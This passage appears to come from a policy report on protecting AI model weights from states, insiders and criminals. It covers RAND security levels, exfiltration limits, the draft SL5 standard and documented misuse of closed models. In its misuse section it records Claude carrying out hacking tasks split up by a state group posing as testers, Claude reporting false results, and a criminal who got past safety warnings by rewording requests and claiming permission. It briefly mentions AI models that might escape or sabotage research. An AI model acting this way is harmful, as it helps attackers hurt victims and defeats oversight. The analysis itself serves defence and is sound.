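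RAND asked its experts how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from OC1 to OC5, and summarised their answers as scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the rough likelihood that one operation by the most capable members of a class would succeed with that vector. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the attacker would probably steal them. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, except where the vector is a way of defeating a particular defence.

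The scores also describe a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

*chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If an operation has a one in ten chance of working, twenty independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND thinks that the leading cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a state could try repeatedly. Attempts on the same developer are not fully independent, though, since a failed one may alert the defenders.

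RAND's descriptions of individual methods show how the number of capable attackers shrinks as the methods get harder.

| Method | Who could use it, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|
| Mass emails that trick people into revealing passwords | Even amateurs, on an enormous scale |
| Guessing weak passwords | Almost anyone, at a cost of a few dollars at most per attack |
| Buying an undisclosed software flaw | Buyers with $10,000 to $2.5 million |
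| Breaking into specialised security hardware | Probably only large organisations with long experience of physical attacks, including skilled states |
| Planting a weakness in a widely used security product or standard | A few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies |
| Breaking the basic encryption that login systems rely on | A few capable states |
| Seizing a data centre by military force | States and exceptionally large criminal organisations |

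At the prices in the third row, the cheapest flaw would use up the whole budget of a professional working alone (OC2 in RAND's attacker classes). The most expensive flaw costs more than twice what a crime syndicate (OC3) spends on an operation, but a quarter of the $10 million budget of a standard state operation (OC4).

Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class of attacker up to crime syndicates and higher for one or both of the state classes. States therefore have few methods that other attackers lack, and much of their advantage must come from using the shared ones more skilfully, more often and in combination. A developer that prepares only for criminals may overlook the eight state-only vectors.

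The estimates are least reliable for the most capable attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but agreed much less about states, especially about how many undisclosed flaws states can use. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and the scores are rough summaries of their opinions, so small differences between scores mean little.

### What a state can add

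A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it. RAND cites its own earlier study, which found that half of the zero-days discovered by professional exploit developers stayed unknown to outsiders for at least five years. A state can therefore stockpile zero-days and use the same one in many operations. RAND warns against judging a target's safety by the price of breaking in, because a state that has already paid for a flaw can reuse it at little extra cost.

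Governments can also use the law to acquire zero-days. Nevo describes Chinese regulations that require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws it finds to the government. He says the government passes them to its hacking units, and the rules severely punish sharing them with almost anyone else. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The number of zero-days an intruder has matters as well as their quality. A developer with several layers of defence may stop an intruder who has two, but an intruder with fifty may have one that works against each layer, including the software meant to detect intrusions.

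Insiders can make much of this unnecessary. Nevo offers a calculation for a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them:

*0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36*

On these figures, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 36 per cent. The result depends heavily on the level of confidence in each employee, which nobody can measure. If that confidence is 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes that each employee behaves independently of the others. It strongly supports giving fewer people access, but it is poor evidence of how often insiders steal.

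An insider can steal without a state's backing, and the trial of Linwei Ding produced no evidence that a state had directed his theft from Google. But a state has more ways to find or create an insider. RAND notes that recruiters can hide whom they work for and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to want more openness about AI. States can also imprison people or threaten their relatives, and RAND cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A state can also train agents first and have them apply for sensitive jobs later. Marcus Klingberg, a Soviet spy, became deputy head of Israel's institute for biological research.

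Suppliers offer a way into organisations that guard their own networks well. In 2019 hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service began an operation against SolarWinds, which supplied software to many large organisations. They put a backdoor into its updates, which about 18,000 organisations installed, and then targeted more than 200 of these more closely, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security company FireEye. Nevo says that people controlled each of these intrusions manually, and that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. A government can also own the supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read messages from dozens of countries that had bought its products.

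A state may be able to seize weights on its own territory openly, without hacking. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Border officials can demand access to a traveller's devices, as American officers did with a NASA engineer's work phone. RAND mostly assumes in its estimates that a foreign state is acting in secret, and it warns that developers have a much harder task in countries whose intelligence services use such powers at home. A developer therefore has to consider which governments have power over the places where it stores copies of its weights, as well as which have skilled hackers.

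For an exceptionally important target, a state can combine these methods. The computer program Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme at a site whose machines were cut off from the internet. According to press reports that RAND cites, the operation involved several front companies and attacks on five suppliers to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB stick. The security company ESET has identified 17 families of malicious software from a 15-year period that were built to reach isolated networks, and suspects that states were behind all of them.

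The size of the file is also less of an obstacle to a patient intruder. RAND assumes that frontier models are easier to guard because they take up terabytes, and somebody may notice so much data leaving. But an intruder who had 14 months, as the SolarWinds hackers did, could move the 1,050-gigabyte model from the earlier example at about 29 kilobytes a second, less than a video call uses. Size therefore protects the weights only if the developer also restricts or inspects what leaves its network. Some forms of eavesdropping, such as measuring a processor's power use, are probably too slow to extract the weights, though they could reveal a short key that decrypts them.

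### The record of known thefts

In October 2026, Alper reported for Reuters that few cases were known in which hostile actors had stolen a model's weights (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). The well-known leaks of LLaMA and Miqu came from people their developers had trusted with copies. The hacker who entered OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023 did not reach its models, and Ding's files concerned chips and the software that runs them. The Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly obtained the models' answers rather than their weights.

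At the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. He also asked what they were doing to prevent such theft. According to Alper, neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

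In the letters, Khanna argued that a hostile non-state group with a stolen advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single theft. The danger from a non-state group depends on what the model can do and whether the group has the hardware to run it. The claim about China is too strong, because China would still need enough accelerators to run the model at scale and the know-how to build the next one.

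The companies may not want to answer fully. Attackers could learn from a list of attempted thefts which ones had been noticed, and admitting to a successful theft would embarrass the developer and alarm its customers. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. Khanna could not compel the companies to reply because he was a member of the minority party. He could gain that power in January, when the Democrats take control of the House, if they keep the committee and make him its chairman.

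### What the silence is worth

A lack of known cases is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because successful thefts tend to stay hidden. RAND notes that most state hacking groups operate inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check the secret information these experts have access to, but the SolarWinds case supports their claim, since its victims included some of the world's best-protected organisations.

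How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that a theft would have come to light:

*odds of a theft, given no news of one = odds beforehand × chance that a theft would stay hidden*

The short public record is fairly good evidence that criminals have seldom stolen frontier weights, but much weaker evidence about intelligence services, whose thefts are more likely to stay hidden. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a certain model, and a 90 per cent chance that such a theft would stay hidden. Hearing nothing lowers the first estimate only to 18 per cent. If the suspected thief is a criminal gang that would probably sell the model or boast about it, and the theft would have only a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden, the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 2. The 20 per cent is invented, but the contrast holds for other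 starting figures.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to buy tens of millions of its answers through false accounts, or to ask it to reconstruct its reasoning. This is indirect evidence that the developers accused of distillation did not have the weights of the models they were questioning. It doesn't rule out theft by the Chinese state, which might use a stolen model only for intelligence work and keep it from companies whose products could reveal the theft.

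A stolen model also becomes easier to detect the more widely the thief uses it. If a company offered it to the public, the original developer could compare the two models' answers and might recognise its own. The most worrying use, in which an intelligence service runs the model on its own machines to search for software flaws, is one of the hardest to observe because outsiders would have no answers to compare.

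### Models that find software flaws

AI models that look for software flaws could help both attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises a theory by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about what happens when both invest more. At low levels of investment, a little more effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a system that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so once both sides search hard enough, the defender finds and repairs nearly all of them, and further investment mostly helps the defender.

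Recent tests suggest that finding software flaws is getting easier, though less dramatically than some announcements imply. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, in 2026 a Microsoft system found 16 new flaws in the part of Windows that handles networks, and Google documented the first case of attackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. The newsletter also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who tried Mythos on the 178,000 lines of the program curl, judged its results no more advanced than those of existing tools. When the security company Forescout tested AI agents, half of the models produced a simple exploit on their own, but only two managed a more complex one.

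A frontier developer should be among the organisations that benefit most from using models for defence, because it has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and early access to its own best model. Its weak point is software and equipment made by others. Nevo calls the infrastructure of machine learning "shockingly insecure", because companies have rushed to market and training software depends on a lot of third-party code. If models help attackers find flaws there faster than the many suppliers repair them, even a well-funded developer could become more vulnerable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that automated searching for flaws could favour states with a lot of computing power, which could already find or buy zero-days for important targets.

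Repairs can also be slow once somebody has found the flaw. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of organisations updated their industrial control systems at least once a month. The survey covered critical infrastructure rather than AI companies, but data centres depend on similar equipment for power and cooling, and the Target thieves entered through a cooling contractor. If defenders eventually repair most software flaws, a state that still wants the weights will have more reason to recruit employees, compromise suppliers and use legal power over data centres.

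## Securing weights against states

RAND recommends five security levels for protecting weights against all these kinds of attack. They use the same scale as its levels for protecting know-how. RAND offers them as a way to measure security, not as a standard for certifying developers.

| Level | Intended to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, logins that need more than a password, prompt software updates |
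| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, physical keys for sensitive logins, tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, approval by several people, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while in use |
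| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks or sealed devices, armed guards, strictly vetted suppliers |

RAND also recommends several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. The number rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states have more undisclosed software flaws to use. If an intruder had an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in four, four layers one in 16, and eight layers one in 256. Layers that share a supplier or an administrator are not independent, so more attempts would succeed.

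RAND makes weaker claims for SL5 than for the lower levels. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state had made a top priority.

### How the central measures work

At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to another server when they need them. SL3 instead restricts the weights to a few centrally managed places, such as one for training and one for serving customers. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

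Requiring approval from several people helps because a thief then needs an accomplice. In the earlier example, 50 employees had full access and each had a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal, so the chance of at least one disloyal employee was 64 per cent. The chance of at least two is 26 per cent, or 6 per cent if only 20 employees have access. A recruiter who targets two people could raise these odds, and an intruder might take over two employees' computers overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the most sensitive code take effect, so that other staff have time to object.

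Most employees need to use a model but not to read its weights. They can use a narrow interface that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. Researchers who fine-tune the model can use a slightly wider interface that passes training signals in and out. The security team has to check what somebody could achieve by using an interface repeatedly. For example, if a function returns one chosen weight, a thief can call it until they have all the weights. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models give full access to the weights, so a developer would have to replace or isolate those tools.

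Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor must decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the key and the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor that runs only approved code. Someone who controls the rest of the computer should then be unable to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In 2024, however, it was not ready for routine use on accelerators, and the available versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

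Measures against insiders start with background checks. At SL3, employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months, and all staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, cited by RAND, colleagues had noticed something worrying beforehand in almost 40 per cent of cases. At SL4, the developer adds monitoring modelled on an American programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also vets its investors, who might otherwise press it to relax its security.

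Protecting the supply chain is harder, because developers buy most of their equipment and much of their software from others. SL4 requires an audit of the code built into all the developer's hardware, and RAND considers accelerators and network cards a particularly large gap. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, since each package depends on so many others. At SL5, the developer makes its own components or buys them from a short list of highly trusted suppliers.

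An isolated network has no outside connections, so people who want to work with the weights have to go to it, and guards control what they carry in and out. At SL5, RAND calls for training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on such a network. Stuxnet infected Iran's nuclear plant despite its isolation, which is one reason isolation is combined with inspections, guards and rules against working alone.

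### Limiting what leaves the network

Limiting the speed of outgoing data can protect the weights even after an intruder has reached them. The time needed to send out a file is:

*time = size in bits ÷ bits per second*

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

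The extra time gives defenders more chances to notice the theft. If they have a 5 per cent chance each day of detecting the intruder, their chance of doing so is 99 per cent over 93 days, but only about half a per cent over 2.2 hours. The limit is useless without monitoring, and 93 days may not be enough. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months, long enough to take the terabyte more than four times at 1 megabit per second.

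The thief may also not need the whole file. Rounding each parameter from one byte to half a byte would cut the time from 93 days to 46, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the time to nine days.

Its suggested limits are therefore much stricter. At SL4, the data leaving the protected machines in a year should not exceed a small share of the size of the weights, for example 5 per cent. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so an intruder with 14 months could take only 58 gigabytes. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an intruder could change a software setting.

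At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, which for a one-terabyte model is twelve times the SL4 example. But several people have to review and approve each transfer, and the data leaves on a disk or similar device that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

Such limits are hard to reconcile with selling access to a model. If 10 million people a day each receive 5,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 200 gigabytes of text a day, enough to use up a year's SL4 allowance in six hours. A limit of 1 megabit per second would allow less than 11 gigabytes a day. The developer therefore needs an outgoing channel large enough to carry the entire model every five days, and an intruder who controls the machines serving the model could try to hide weights in the answers.

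Limits on individual accounts help somewhat. At 100 tokens per second, a figure RAND uses as an example, an account receives about 400 bytes a second and would need 79 years to receive a terabyte, even if its answers contained only stolen data. But 25,000 accounts, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's spring campaign, could receive it in 28 hours. These accounts would be conspicuous because they would be receiving streams of unreadable text, one of the signs RAND wants developers to watch for. Disguising the data as ordinary prose would make it less conspicuous but slow the theft considerably.

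RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt that work. Who is right probably depends on how the model is used. A group of researchers can do a lot within 50 gigabytes a year, but that is too little for a popular chatbot.

For public services at SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already keep their most valuable keys in similar devices. RAND knew of no such device for language models in 2024, and building one that many accelerators could share at full speed was still an unsolved engineering problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protection against top-tier adversaries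 one of the field's hardest problems and, like RAND, recommends hardware that enforces custody of weights. It adds that such hardware could help countries verify one another's promises about how they use their models.

### The first SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

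The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as a set of additions to the American government's main catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

All work on the most sensitive models takes place on an isolated network, which may link several sites through encrypted connections. Data on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers in turn, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Inside the network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", which have their own limits on outgoing data. Only tested and approved code may run there, and nobody may write programs interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run outside the enclaves, where looser rules let researchers work faster.

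The sites follow American standards for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and visitors pass through two interlocking doors. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two fully vetted people must be present at all times. A skilled eavesdropper can extract information from the radio emissions of the enclave machines, so shielded cabinets weaken those emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

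The accelerators also need protections that current ones lack. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that its host computer can't read the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, this protection depends partly on the host's main processor, and commercial accelerators are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Approved operations can also leak data if an intruder runs them in an unexpected order. Chip designers have to plan for all of this before production, so developers have to request it before they need SL5.

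The draft leaves several of the hardest decisions unresolved. It sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data, which each developer must choose based on the size of its model and the threat. It leaves specific measures against AI models that try to escape or sabotage research to later versions, although many of the defences against states would also help against these models. It also leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has planted. A company's own security chief may certify its buildings, but the draft does not settle whether this provides any real assurance.

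They do not estimate how much the rules would reduce productivity, but several would clearly slow researchers down. Engineers could not test changes directly on the weights. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites might therefore be impossible, or might require the sites to exchange results by courier once a day.

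The public also cannot reach anything on the isolated network, so a developer could not sell access to a model kept there. Thiergart and colleagues designed the draft mainly for a developer that uses its models mostly internally, to automate AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from that work than from customers. Testing that assumption would be very expensive for a company that depends on sales today.

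### Where developers stand

Developers describe their security mostly in their own safety policies and reports, which outsiders can rarely check. Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which does not correspond exactly to RAND's. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 protections, which the company first applied when it released Claude Opus 4. They include measures against both weight theft and misuse.

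In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It also did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. The standard might still have required protection against an opportunist like Linwei Ding, but not against an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

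Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive and aim for RAND's SL4, though this does not mean it has reached SL4 itself. According to a summary of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic thinks it may be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and cites RAND's finding that SL5 was "currently not possible".

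Models' growing ability to break into computers has since affected these assessments. A blog post on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that concern about cyberattacks drove more of the changes than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. The post also notes that Anthropic's policy sets no danger threshold for offensive cyber skills.

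Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers directly to RAND's scale and recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of the same year requires stronger security controls once the company rates a model's abilities as "High". Both frameworks set goals, which are not evidence that the companies have met them.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since developers do not publish the information. If she was right, the typical developer in 2025 could not reliably stop a crime syndicate, let alone a leading state. Developers have had strong reasons to improve since then.

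### What only governments can supply

A private employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't consult intelligence files on foreign agents. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the questionnaire that Americans complete for a security clearance, followed by interviews for the most sensitive posts. They concede that this may not be enough against a top-priority state operation. Laws in some US states, including California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. Overcoming these limits could require classified contracts, agreements to share information or new legal powers.

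Government agencies also know more about who is attacking and how. RAND wants counterintelligence support for executives and for employees who handle the weights, because a foreign service might threaten or blackmail them. It also expects that developers will need official advice on tamper-proof hardware and on which suppliers to trust. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than commercial ones, but only government agencies and their contractors can buy them.

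The existing clearance system would not suit AI companies well. Thiergart considers it too slow for the industry, and says developers depend on a very large number of foreign engineers, some of whom could not be replaced. She also thinks the extreme separation of staff used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Governments could instead adapt their methods, let their own hackers test developers' defences, and reward good security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

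Legal duties are much less specific than RAND's security levels. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

### Objections to the highest levels

SL5 may come too late to stop states from stealing several generations of models, since even the task force does not expect it before 2028. It is still worth starting early, because nobody can redesign a chip or build a shielded data centre in a few months. Lower levels are useful in the meantime. SL3 would stop many criminals and force a state to use more skilled people and rarer software flaws. Thiergart thinks developers are about three years late but can still make attacks much more expensive.

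Slower research is a more serious problem for a company with competitors. If strict security slows one developer and its rivals ignore the rules, the rivals may overtake it, leaving the best weights with the companies that protect them least. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Narrow interfaces reduce the conflict between security and research speed because many researchers can work through them. The SL5 draft also keeps most experiments outside the enclaves to reduce this conflict. No developer has published results from working under such rules, so it is unknown whether these measures are enough.

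Close cooperation would also give governments more power over AI companies. An agency that decides who may work with the weights could exclude critics or foreigners, and one that approves hardware could secretly weaken it. Developers and customers outside the United States have good reason to worry about such tampering, given the history of Crypto AG, whose owners included the CIA. Private certification avoids some of the problem but provides weaker assurance. A developer could also buy from suppliers in different countries, as the SL5 draft's rule on encryption devices would allow, so that no single government controlled every layer.

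Thiergart argues that protecting weights is useful even if similar models become public within months, because security also prevents sabotage. She expects sabotage to become more tempting when two countries are close together and using AI to speed up their research. This is a good argument for protecting a developer's systems, but the benefit of preventing theft depends on how far the model is ahead. A three-month lead may not justify an isolated building, but if the model can find software flaws that no public model can, guarding it gives defenders those months to repair them, provided that the developer had the building ready before it trained the model.

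## Which routes are open to which actors

How much a developer gains by guarding its weights depends on what else a would-be thief could do. A leading cyber power can try every route to a frontier model, while a small extremist group can do little more than download a published one. Both can also use a closed model without obtaining a copy, by opening an account with its developer.

### The routes compared

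The table compares an ordinary account with the four routes to a copy. The costs and delays come from the earlier estimates, and the delays count from the day the closed model goes on sale. The entries on detection are rough judgements, because nobody knows how many attempts go unnoticed.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Quality | Chance of detection | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | A subscription or a charge per token | None | The original, with its safeguards | Considerable, since the provider can log every request | None |
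| Public release | Free | Three to ten months | Close on many tests, weaker on long tasks | Very low | From a few accelerators to more than 20 |
| Distillation | About $1.4 million for a large campaign, far less for one skill | Weeks to months | A partial imitation | High for large campaigns, low for a few thousand answers | Modest for training, then as for a public release |
| Replication | About $700 million for the final run | Months for a close rival, years for others | Similar, if it succeeds | Low, though a huge data centre is hard to hide | About 100,000 accelerators |
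| Theft | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation, $1 billion for a top-priority one | Possible before the launch, but preparations may take years | The original, without the provider's filters | Low for the best states, higher for others | At least eight accelerators for a model with a trillion parameters |

A leading cyber power has the specialists to steal a model, and may also have companies that can distil or replicate one. China has both, so it would gain less from a theft than a power without strong developers would.

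A smaller state could probably afford the standard state operation that RAND describes, but the hundred specialists it requires are harder to find. Few such states could pay for a frontier training run.

A criminal group wants a model mainly for fraud and extortion. With a budget of $1 million it might break into a poorly protected developer, but it has little reason to try when it can download a slightly older model for free. An extremist group with a few members lacks both the money and the skills to steal a model. If it has only a home computer, the best model it can run may be up to a year behind the frontier.

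### What states do with ordinary accounts

States, including some that could attempt a theft, already use closed models as customers. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected one such customer, a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. MITRE, which maintains a public database of attack techniques, more cautiously calls the group "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

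The group used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the model run commands on a computer. The group's own software divided each attack into small tasks, such as testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then found flaws, exploited them and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved each major step. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person reviewed the result in two to ten minutes.

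Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the hacking operation. Claude also reported false results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. They relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which suggests that the model mainly saved them labour. Using Claude also exposed their operation to an American company, which closed their accounts over ten days, warned victims and informed the authorities.

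A Russian espionage group took the same risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group known from earlier public reports, and counts more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

Reports also describe smaller states using AI models. Iranian government hackers used them to look up official email addresses, and a North Korean group used Google's Gemini to profile valuable targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways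 of exploiting them.

Google (2026) said in February 2026 that it had not seen such hacking groups attack frontier models directly, but had often seen private companies try to extract its models' abilities through queries. This fits the distillation cases, where the accused are also companies. It is weaker evidence about theft, since successful intrusions tend to stay hidden.

### Criminals, activists and firms for hire

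Criminals often avoid paying for accounts by stealing somebody else's. Anthropic describes how affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, found victims' API keys and used them to run further attacks. API keys are codes that give a program access to a paid service. One key kept working for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the requests appeared under the victim's name.

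Some criminals claim to have their own models. The makers of Xanthorox sold it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial APIs whose safeguards the makers had bypassed. At least in this case, the sellers found it easier to misuse a closed model than to build their own or even run a published one.

Lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude through stolen access keys for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14, and built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. This is the closest documented case to that of a small extremist group, though the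 activist's aim was exposure rather than violence.

Propagandists also use closed models. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Goldstein and colleagues had warned in 2023 that marketing firms would pass a developer's checks. The text was cheap to produce, but most of the articles drew little response from real readers.

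### Open-weight models in practice

Far fewer publicly documented attacks clearly used an open-weight model. The main examples are the 2022 posts on 4chan and the 2026 intrusions at South Korean banks, though the model's contribution to the bank intrusions is unclear.

Some attacks may have used open-weight models without anyone being able to tell. One example is a zero-day exploit, apparently built with AI, that Google Threat Intelligence Group documented in May 2026. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. It contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, both typical of machine-written code. Google did not think Gemini had written it, but the code did not show which other model had.

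*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case with better evidence. The security company OALABS Research obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the details. His name was revealed because he had edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks.

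Uren thinks the man could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, but this judgement is not based on a test. Uren also says that attackers cannot yet ask an open-weight model to conduct a fully automated campaign, though experts already use such models to work faster. So for ordinary criminals, the choice between an account with a hosted model and a downloaded model may depend more on convenience than on ability.

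### What providers can see and stop

Besides logging requests and closing accounts, a provider can block a request before the model responds and warn a victim during an attack. But the provider cannot see what the attacker does with other tools, and it can rarely tell from a request whether the customer is a criminal or an honest security tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, the man in Addis Ababa received one warning from GPT-5.2 and nine from Opus 4.5. Each time, he reworded his request, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted. The companies may have noticed more than his files show, but they did not stop him in time.

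Most of the evidence on misuse comes from these same providers, which distorts the picture. The bias is easy to calculate:

*closed models' share of known cases = known cases on closed models ÷ all known cases*

Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, half through accounts with closed-model providers and half with open-weight models on their own machines. If providers catch 40 per cent of the account holders, 200 cases become known. If investigators can name the model in only 2 per cent of the other attacks, 10 more become known. Closed models then account for 95 per cent of the known cases, although only half of the attackers used them. These figures are invented, but any large difference in detection would skew the known cases in a similar way.

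The known cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server and several of his passwords. An intelligence service that spreads its requests over many accounts, or runs a model on its own machines, is less likely to appear in reports.

Providers then choose what to publish. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number because enough was known about what the users had done. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

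The share of users whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study is good evidence of what people try to do with Claude, but it cannot show how many attackers use AI or which models they prefer.

### Vetted access

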